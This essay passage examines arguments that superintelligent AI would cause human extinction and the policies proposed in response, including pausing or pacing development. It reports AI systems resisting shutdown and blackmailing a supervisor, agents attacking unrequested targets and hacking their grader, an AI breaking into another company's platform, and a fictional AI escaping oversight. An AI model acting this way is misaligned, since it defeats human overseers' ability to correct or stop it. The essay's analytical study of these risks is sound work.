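# How to justify a confident claim that AI threatens human survival, and the policy built on it

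## What the claim says and what it is used to support

Many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could kill everyone. A smaller group believes that a powerful enough system built with current methods almost certainly would, and that governments must therefore stop or slow the work that leads to it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) give the best-known version of that argument in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

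They fear a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. A program that writes better code than any engineer would not qualify if people could still plan or negotiate better than it can. Some writers describe it more loosely. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an older introduction for lay readers, requires only a mind "much more intelligent than any human", and others write of "smarter-than-human AI". Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so every claim about what one would do is a forecast.

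The danger is supposed to come from misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on the problem at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, describes alignment as "making the machines do what we want" in TIME's profile *Geoffrey Irving*. Mild misalignment already occurs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, another company's AI development platform, during a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to hack the "grader" that scored them. The incident injured nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries about a later swarm that is just as misaligned and more capable.

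Such a swarm may arrive sooner because AI systems are doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei writes that this has sped up progress drastically since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Faster progress gives engineers less time to find a fault in one generation of systems before those systems help build the next.

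An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably serious, permanent loss of humanity's control or potential. A world in which people survive but can never again decide anything important would count. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently think it more likely than existential catastrophe as a whole.

### From the 2023 pause letter to September 2026

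In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) recalls signing it and quotes its main clause: "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The rest of the sentence places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

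Governments answered with a series of summits, from Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 to New Delhi in February 2026. The first summit led to an international review of the evidence. In its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks comes in slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

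Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025. Four months later, the head of Anthropic was still distancing himself from calls like theirs. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent and had demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

The Hugging Face incident took place in the summer of 2026. In July, more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter urging the US government to develop measures to slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". He thought private companies should not be making such a decision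 alone. He also thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, then wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans as ">10% within the next decade" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

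In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei argued for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. President Trump was not persuaded and said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* in The Times of Israel.

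In 2023 the leading AI companies could ignore a request for a pause. By mid-September 2026 their own heads wanted a slower pace, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for legislation to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz noted that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. Legislators and voters now have to choose among specific measures, and a general sense of alarm is little help in deciding which to support.

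### The danger and the remedy are separate claims

The claim that AI would probably kill us needs different support from the claim that we should therefore adopt a particular policy, and people who agree about the danger often disagree about the remedy. A reader can miss the step from one claim to the other when they appear close together. One sentence of the advertising copy for Penguin's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains both Yudkowsky and Soares's warning of a "global suicide bomb" and their demand that work on superintelligence stop at once. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) moves in a few paragraphs from "about a 50% chance we all die" to the conclusion that the time to pause is now. Both are open about what they advocate, and MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, even offers a draft treaty among the book's online resources.

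Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning and kept his job at the company Coxon had just left. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting Amodei's industry police itself. Irving wants a pause in TIME, but in 80,000 Hours' summary of a podcast interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, his recommendation is to "slow AI development now". The milder wording may be the summariser's, but an argument for a slowdown is not automatically an argument for a pause, or vice versa.

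To argue from the danger to a particular law, an advocate needs a baseline, meaning the future expected without that law. That future may not be an unrestrained race. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access to its work, and OpenAI has shown that it will hold a model back for a while. A law would add less if such practices last than if companies abandon them as soon as a rival pulls ahead.

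The advocate also needs to compare the proposed policy with its alternatives. A pause could be better than doing nothing but worse than pacing, an international treaty, or outside inspection of the laboratories.

Each option on the list needs an estimate of its risk reduction, which is the probability of catastrophe under the baseline minus the probability under the policy, in percentage points. Amodei's views on slowing AI show how much the case for a policy can depend on this estimate. He was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, yet he thinks slowing AI in 2023 would have "made little sense", because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With the models of 2026 to study, he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He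 has also grown more worried since 2023, but this part of his reasoning concerns only how much the extra time would help.

He also sees a limit to how much American companies should slow down. If they slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, he writes, those projects will pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. David Sacks, a former Trump official, uses the same argument to oppose any slowdown. If they are right, a stricter policy can do less good than a looser one, or even do harm.

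Finally, a pause could also do harm. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who shares that expectation has to count the people who would die waiting for cures during a pause, along with whatever money the delay would cost.

A high estimate of the risk does not imply that a policy would reduce it much, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one senator puts the risk of extinction at 50% under the baseline and thinks a national pause would lower it to 48%, because developers abroad would carry on. Another senator puts the risk at 10% and thinks the same pause would lower it to 4%, because she expects other countries to follow. The second senator expects three times the risk reduction, 6 percentage points against 2, even though she thinks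 the baseline risk is much lower. If they agree on the drawbacks of the pause, she has the better reason to vote for it.

### What a claim must fix before anyone can judge it

A claim about the danger itself can also be too vague to assess. The speaker has to specify the outcome, the condition, the time span and the confidence before anyone can tell whether the claim is true, or whether two people who make it agree.

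People discussing AI risk can easily shift from one outcome to another. In the exchange after Coxon's resignation, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is closer to existential catastrophe than to extinction alone. The shift can also be towards a less severe outcome. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet, and he puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Berkowitz listed this among the "doom scenarios", although the damage would be on the scale of a large financial crisis and nearly everyone would survive.

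The condition is whatever has to happen first. A conditional claim concerns what follows if someone does something, such as building superintelligence with present methods. An unconditional claim concerns what will happen, all things considered. If superintelligence is the only route by which AI could cause extinction, the two fit together like this:

chance of extinction = chance that someone builds it × chance of extinction if someone does

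Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century and a 95% chance that it kills everyone if built. Another puts those chances at 95% and 40%. Both arrive at a 38% chance of extinction from superintelligence, so a newspaper that reports only that figure leaves out their disagreement. But the first forecaster has good reason to focus on preventing construction, while the second, who thinks construction is almost unavoidable, will want it done more safely.

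Conditions also matter because the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI systems and how societies govern them. Amodei (2026) makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Any single number for "the risk from AI" therefore rests on assumptions about what people will do, even if the speaker does not state them.

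A claim's time span can get lost when the claim is retold. Coxon wrote that AI builders believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" but gave no probability. Hubinger gave a probability and a longer span, ending in September 2036. Less than two weeks later, The Irish Times published *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a headline that matches neither man's statement and looks like a blend of both. For illustration, if the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and equal in every year, the risk up to the end of 2030 would be about 4%, well below the headline's 10%. A claim with no time span can never turn out false, because the catastrophe could always still happen later.

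The word "could" conveys little about how confident a speaker is, because one person uses it for a chance of one in a thousand and another for an even chance. A percentage is better, but the speaker also needs to say how firm it is. Someone who says 50% after working through a detailed model means something different from someone who says 50% because she cannot tell.

### Four public claims in that form

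| Claim | Outcome | Condition | Time span | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Extinction | None stated | None | None stated |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | None stated | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies | None stated; the cause is the development of smarter-than-human AI | None for the deaths; actions over two to ten years decide | About 50%, without precision |
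| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Everyone on Earth dies | Someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding | None | Flat assertion, no number |

The 2023 statement specifies the outcome, extinction, but little else. A signatory could honestly think the risk was 1% or 90%, this decade or next century, which presumably helped to gather so many names. Calling extinction a "global priority" supports giving the problem more attention and money, but it doesn't help in choosing between a pause and pacing.

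Hubinger's claim is much more specific. The percentage is his own; Coxon, whose resignation prompted the claim, gave none. "More than 10%" sets a minimum but no maximum, so Hubinger might privately think the risk is 12% or 60%. It is also unclear what the figure is conditional on. Maxwell reports that Hubinger rates the risk from existing models as low, so the figure must depend on systems that companies have yet to build, and therefore on how likely he thinks those systems are within ten years. If he put that likelihood at 50% (an invented figure), the risk given that they arrive would be above 20%. Maxwell's own summary changes "more than 10%" to "a 10% chance" and adds "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger's post does not contain. That condition would limit the figure to futures in which safety work falls short, whereas Hubinger's wording seems to cover every future, including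 those in which the safeguards arrive.

Irving says he is "not claiming precision". He gives 50% because several basic debates about AI remain unresolved, and he doubts that anyone will resolve them before it is too late to change course. His two to ten years is the period in which human action will decide the outcome, and people could die well after it ends. He also does not tie the 50% to a date for superintelligence. Reed, summarising the podcast interview, reports that Irving thinks it could come within two to three years but readily accepts that it might take 10 to 20.

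It is also unclear whether Irving's 50% is the risk if governments do nothing or the risk after allowing for the chance that they act. This matters when the claim is used to argue for a pause, because a forecast that already allows for a possible pause can't simply be used as the risk without one. Suppose, for illustration, that he thinks a worldwide pause has a 30% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%. If 50% is his overall forecast, the risk without a pause must be about 67%, so a pause would reduce it by 57 percentage points. If 50% is already the risk without a pause, the same pause would reduce it by 40 points.

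Yudkowsky and Soares make the boldest of the four claims. Their title gives only part of its condition, that someone builds superintelligence, and leaves out how. In the book, they write that everyone dies if any group builds it using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI (quoted in a Lawfare review). This allows that people might one day build it safely by other means, and a halt until then could be enough, whereas the title alone suggests that nobody should ever build it. They leave room for a safe route when they write that "the situation is not hopeless" (quoted by the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped).

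The wording is still open to dispute. AI methods change every year, and "remotely like" gives no test for when they have changed enough, so a defender can stretch the phrase to cover any new technique and a critic can declare it out of date. The publisher's description gives a timescale of "years or decades" for superintelligence, but the claim itself includes no estimate of how likely someone is to build it or how soon death would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares also give no percentage, but "will die" amounts to near certainty about a machine that nobody has yet seen. Most of that certainty has to come from argument because there is so little experience to draw on.

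## Arguing from smarter machines to human extinction

In the first part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue largely through analogies and parables. Underneath these lie five premises:

1. Engineers train AI systems instead of designing them, and do not understand in detail what the training produces.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its makers intended.
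3. Almost any other goals, pursued far enough, leave no room for humans.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Developers get no second try, because nobody would survive the first serious failure to learn from it.

If all five hold, anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods kills everyone. Reviewers disagree about where the argument is weakest. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy Lee accepts that engineers cannot control an AI's goals but doubts that it would gain enough power to kill everyone. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* readily accepts the claim about power but is unsure about the one about goals. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) lists the questions he thinks the argument leaves open: how hard alignment is,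 whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

Each premise has a weak form and a strong form. The weak forms are enough to show that building a superintelligence would be dangerous. Showing that it would almost certainly kill everyone requires the strong form of every premise, because an argument cannot make its conclusion more certain than its least certain premise.

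| Premise | Weak form, enough for a danger | Strong form, needed for near-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, not designed | Engineers cannot read a system's goals from its inner workings today | They will still be unable to when someone builds a superintelligence |
| Unintended goals | Training sometimes goes wrong | Training almost always goes wrong, and badly |
| No room for humans | Some unintended goals would lead a system to kill people | Nearly all would, and the system would resist shutdown |
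| Winning | A superintelligence might defeat humanity | It would win even if people had other AI systems on their side |
| No second try | Some failures would be irreversible | The first serious failure would be, and work on weaker systems would not have prepared anyone for it |

### The melting ice cube and the story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know when or how the disaster will happen, and they think their argument does not depend on knowing. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of warm water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will end up. They think people can likewise predict how a future with superintelligence will end without foreseeing the details. On their book's website, *Why did you pick this setup?* defines an "easy call" about the future as one where almost all pathways have the same endpoint.

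The second part of the book describes one such pathway. An AI called Sable evades its safety guardrails, steals a copy of itself and runs it where nobody is watching. It releases a virus that seems mild but causes many kinds of cancer, knowing that people will turn to AI for the cures. Later it improves itself into a full superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

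The authors don't offer this story as a forecast. They set it close to the present because that was easier to write, and they warn that any of its details could be wrong. They also sketch other openings, including one in which AI progress stalls for years and one in which it never jumps. They write that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing, but that the arguments in the first part "ultimately carry the case".

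That answers part of the complaint, made in the essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the website of the AI company Mechanize, that the book offers parables and vague theory instead of evidence. A hole in the Sable story does not refute the argument, but the story, however gripping, gives little reason to believe the argument beyond showing how its premises could fit together.

The ice cube comparison has two weaknesses. Physicists can treat the possible arrangements of the molecules as equally likely, and far more of those arrangements are melted than frozen, but nobody has a comparable count of humanity's possible futures. Molecules also have no goals, whereas many people will be trying to survive and may find a path that would be rare if everyone chose at random.

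Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write a detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Their confidence about the outcome therefore rests on their premises about AI's goals and power, and anyone who doubts those premises has no separate reason to believe that every path ends in extinction.

### What training produces

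To build a large language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, into a repetitive mathematical structure. An optimisation algorithm then spends months working through trillions of words and adjusting the weights to improve the model's performance. The final weights determine how the model behaves, but nobody can look at 500 billion of them and work out what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". They compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

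Few critics dispute that these systems are opaque, but an opaque system can still be reliable. The Argument's reviewer points out that a chatbot will answer "four" every time someone asks it for 2+2. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a reason to think that a superintelligence's goals would be less reliable than its arithmetic.

They use "goal" to describe how a system behaves, not what it feels. They say the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. They expect any system trained to succeed at hard tasks to acquire wants in this sense.

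Yudkowsky and Soares then use evolution to argue that AI will want the wrong things. Natural selection favoured whatever helped organisms survive and reproduce, and it produced people who crave ice cream, use contraception and join monasteries. It also gave peacocks tails that slow their escape from predators. Someone who knew only what selection favoured could not have predicted any of this, and they think engineers are in the same position with AI.

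They illustrate the point with Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users engaged. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, retells the Mink stories in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts people in cages and forces them to chat with constant delight. In a second version, with one complication added, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the humans. In a third, strings of nonsense score higher than conversation on its measure of engagement, and in a fourth it prefers its partners angry. Before it is powerful, Mink says it wants to have good chats with people, because saying so keeps the company happy.

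Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, run clever test cases and make changes, and no companies that needed a useful product and had to obey the law. This is a good objection to the strong form of the premise. Evolution is a single precedent, which shows that a selection process can produce minds with goals that differ from what it selects for, but not how often that will happen when people supervise the process.

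Mink's false answers are the best reply to Kraus, because tests would help less if a system had learned to behave well whenever it might be under test. But to make this reply, Yudkowsky and Soares must also assume that dangerous systems will usually try to deceive their makers and usually succeed.

They also assume that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals. The Argument's reviewer calls this one of two premises they barely defend, and thinks it is where most intelligent critics disagree with them. Many people imagine a much better ChatGPT that would help cure cancer and have no projects of its own. But the reviewer adds that companies are also trying to build AI "employees" that act independently, and that even a chatbot sometimes has to plan its research and work around errors to answer a question. Even if a harmless kind of superintelligence is possible, then,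 safety would require every developer to build only that kind.

Kraus's main hope is that developers could use AI to speed up alignment research. The authors answer that any AI able to discover the right techniques would be too smart and dangerous to trust. They add on the book's website that "humans simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds that rather bold, and it is a lot to claim about a field in which people have only begun to use capable AI. He thinks it is hard to rule out systems that are smart enough to provide useful insights and safe enough not to kill anyone.

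### Why wrong goals would be deadly, and the off switch

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could kill people without hating them. It might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere, produce too much waste heat, or wipe out humanity to stop anyone from building a rival AI. An AI whose goals include keeping people alive would be an exception, so their argument that almost any outcome of training leads to extinction depends on training leaving the AI with almost no concern for human welfare. An AI with many strange goals and some concern for people might leave them a good deal of room to live.

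The obvious safeguard is to switch a dangerous system off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) asks how hard it would be to design an agent that shuts down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He calls this the catastrophic shutdown problem and finds that none of four leading arguments shows it to be difficult without substantial further assumptions or evidence.

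The oldest argument is that an agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, so almost any agent will avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that an agent can have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want. An existential catastrophe would also greatly set back many other goals. The argument therefore works only if the agent gives human welfare no weight, or so little that other goals override it.

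Other researchers point to experiments. In one, Anthropic's model Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would deactivate them. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

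Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated resistance to shutdown in three leading models by explaining how to carry it out. Thorstad concludes that these results support modest claims about some systems in some situations. No model in Schlatter's study caused a catastrophe, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

Other arguments are mathematical. Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can raise or lower the chance that someone presses its off button, or leave the button alone. He proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if it keeps running will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing the button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

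Thorstad answers with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when he asks. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. The request would also be evidence that continuing might be disastrous, so an AI that wanted to avoid disaster might choose to stop.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar study how an agent would behave in situations it never met in training. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have led to the best performance in training. If one such goal favours shutdown, another can be made by swapping the value it places on being off with the value it places on a state that was absent from training and that the agent could keep returning to. The new goal fits the training record just as well, but an agent that has this goal and cares enough about the distant future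 will not choose shutdown. The chance that the agent accepts shutdown is therefore at most one half, and it approaches zero as more of these states are added.

Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because AI systems apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, he expects that if a model refuses to steal an ordinary garden snake, it will probably refuse to steal an albino snake too. The prediction about the ice cube is safe because a similar assumption holds for molecules. If equal likelihood fails for an AI's goals, a large number of conceivable bad goals is weak evidence about the chance of getting one.

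Thorstad's replies work best for an agent that cares at least somewhat about people. His dog does not always do what he wants, he writes, "but he will not eat me". Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the comparison, because they expect training to produce an alien mind with no such concern. If they are right, most of Thorstad's objections lose their force. The danger of an AI that refuses to stop therefore depends heavily on how badly training goes wrong, so it adds little independent support to the case for expecting extinction.

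Thorstad also warns that overestimating the problem has a downside. To stop agents from resisting shutdown, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained them to be neutral about how long they keep running. In Thorstad's example, an agent collecting coins on a small grid can press a button to extend the game from two moves to five. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. The neutral agent chooses between the short and long games at random, and would do so no matter how many coins the long game offered.

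### Whether a superintelligence would win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The switches in a computer chip work far faster than neurons, so an AI could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also copy itself in minutes and use technologies that people have not yet discovered.

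The Argument's reviewer prefers to compare humans to small children trying to fool their parents. The children leave superglue on the floor and on their own hands because they lack the experience to know what will give them away. The reviewer thinks human plans to imprison a superintelligence resemble five-year-olds' plans to steal biscuits. People might well fail to carry out even a perfect plan, since governments cannot reliably keep advanced chips from a rival country and users already run code from AI systems without checking it.

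Lee thinks this greatly overrates what intelligence can do without experience. The authors guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design new forms of life. Yet they also argue that evolution is too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict its results. Lee accepts that and applies it to the AI. If living things, battles and elections are too complex for any mind to predict fully, a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail.

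The authors' own view of training partly answers this. Engineers built powerful AI without understanding it, so a superintelligence might build powerful biology without fully understanding that. The authors add that it would use simulations and extract more from existing data, build in wide margins for error, and devote its first experiments to making faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed research up a great deal, but doubts that an AI only moderately smarter than people could easily invent self-copying microscopic factories. The answer therefore supports faster science, but not the one-week timescale that the authors imagine.

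Lee also rejects chess as a model of conflict. Chess players see the whole board and start with equal forces, so a small advantage in skill can be decisive. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, and it could not see everything they were doing. Brilliant scientists such as Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but less brilliant politicians stayed in charge, which shows that intelligence does not automatically bring power. But Fermi and Turing were not trying to overthrow their governments, and they could not make many copies of themselves, as an AI might.

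Lee's best objection is that people would have AI on their side too. A person who plays chess against a computer can run a second copy of the program, follow its advice and win about half the time. He argues that the relevant contest is between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. He expects the first superhuman system to be only slightly smarter than the cleverest people, and rivals to catch up within months.

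Yudkowsky and Soares respond that humanity would not know how to keep any of these systems on its side, and that the systems might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Lee's defence therefore needs some powerful AIs to be trustworthy, yet he agrees with them that nobody can make AI predictably follow instructions. He expects that developers will still be able to copy leading models and give the copies different goals, as they can now. Kraus suggests that even imperfect alignment could stop the systems from conspiring on a large scale, which may be all Lee's defence requires.

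Kraus also points out that people could strengthen each obstacle that Sable overcomes. Companies could guard their models better, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI monitors could read an advanced system's outputs and memories for signs of plotting. Sable is difficult to watch partly because the scenario lets it reason in raw numbers instead of words. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video retelling, the strongest models lacked that ability, but it could plausibly arrive within a few years. Precautions such as Kraus's would lower the chance of an AI victory, and anyone nearly certain of that victory has to assume they would help very little.

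### Pinker and Alexander on what intelligence is

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of intelligence behind these scenarios. In Pinker (2026), *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in September, he called most of the scenarios "preposterous". As Alexander quotes him, he thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity, running from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and like Lee, he says it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

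In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied in October that his argument needs nothing so ambitious. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will stop just below the human level.

He also brings up Pinker's record. GPT-3 could not add one trophy to two, and in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

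Alexander argues that intelligence is more than a loose collection of skills. He points to *g*, the general factor psychologists use to summarise the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. He cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds. The pattern seems to hold for AI too, since the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in either.

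Pinker answered on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), where he stood by his original objection and called intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. Robbins (2026) awards him a point for this in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, makes a similar argument and notes that two researchers collected about seventy expert definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed.

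Alexander has the stronger argument on whether machines could surpass people. An AI could overtake them at one mental task after another until it counted as a superintelligence, whether or not a single quantity underlies all the tasks. But a general factor shows only that abilities rise together, not how much control over the world a given rise would bring or how many experiments an AI could skip, so Pinker's point about knowledge still stands.

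Pinker notes that even Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. A reader can agree with everything Alexander says about intelligence and still think humanity will probably survive.

### One attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares use three comparisons to argue that developers must succeed the first time. Some faults in a space probe appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker who looks for any case its designers missed, and here the attacker could be the AI itself.

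Kraus proposes a gradual alternative in which developers use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. The authors reply that an AI too weak to kill anyone operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, so methods that worked on the first may fail on the second. Kraus asks why the difference should be so sharp. He suggests they may expect AI to leap ahead at some threshold, as humans left chimpanzees behind once their brains had grown a few times larger. The Argument's reviewer considers a laboratory stumbling into superintelligence overnight the weakest part of their case.

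The argument does not depend on a sudden leap in ability, however. In one of the alternative openings on the book's website, progress stays gradual and engineers patch each problem as it appears. Then one day AI systems become just strong enough to defeat humanity if they acted together. A small increase in ability could matter enormously if it allowed a rebellion to succeed that would otherwise have failed.

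Gradual progress removes the reason to expect every earlier lesson to fail. If new systems differ only slightly from their predecessors, methods that gave the older systems decent goals should mostly work on the new ones. They would fail if the older systems had behaved well only because they could not yet win against humans. So without a sudden leap in capability, the claim that there is no second try depends on widespread deception that nobody catches.

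Kraus also thinks the authors assume too passive a world. In their scenario, Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. When Sable causes a plague that lasts for years, nobody suspects an AI. The authors reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". That may be so, but even a clumsy response could give people more time, and the real events of 2026 have already caused much alarm inside the AI companies.

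### How a danger becomes a near-certainty

Most critics accept that engineers train AI without fully understanding it, yet remain unsure of the outcome, so this premise does little to show that death is nearly certain rather than a serious danger. The premise that AI would have deadly goals holds only if training almost entirely fails to make AI care about human welfare. Near-certainty therefore rests mainly on three claims: that training will almost always fail this badly, that an AI would win even against people with AI help and good defences, and that nothing learned from weaker systems would prevent the disaster. The case for all three relies heavily on analogies to evolution, old armies and space probes, which illustrate well how things could go wrong but are poor evidence of how often they would.

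Two of the three also depend on speed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Someone can accept that machines will surpass people at most mental work and still expect it to happen slowly enough for rival systems to keep pace and for developers to correct mistakes. Evidence that AI keeps improving supports the claim about direction, but it supports near-certain extinction only if the improvement is also too fast for either of those things to happen.

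The typical mistake is to conclude that AI will kill us because nobody can guarantee that it is safe. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to stop building it, but doesn't show that it would kill us. Yudkowsky and Soares write that developers can't make an AI obedient "just by training it to be nice and hoping". That is a convincing warning against trusting present methods, but it doesn't establish whether such an AI would be harmless, somewhat harmful or deadly. They conclude that it would be deadly because they expect "an alien mechanical mind" with little use for people.

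Alexander writes in his review that MIRI's staff seem to put the probability of extinction at around 95 to 99%, and Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that the man had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. The book's arguments make it reasonable to treat extinction as a substantial risk, but they don't justify probabilities that high. The Argument's reviewer, who thinks no company should be building superintelligence, still found that the authors prove "a fair bit less" than they state.

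The ban they propose may be justified even without near-certainty of extinction. The same reviewer explains Yudkowsky's attitude by analogy with a plane that has an even chance of crashing, which any sensible person would ground before calling the engineers. Critics make the opposite mistake if they treat a gap in the argument for extinction as evidence of safety. Thorstad shows that several arguments about shutdown need further support, but he leaves open how a superintelligence would respond if someone tried to switch it off.

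## Putting a probability on the claim

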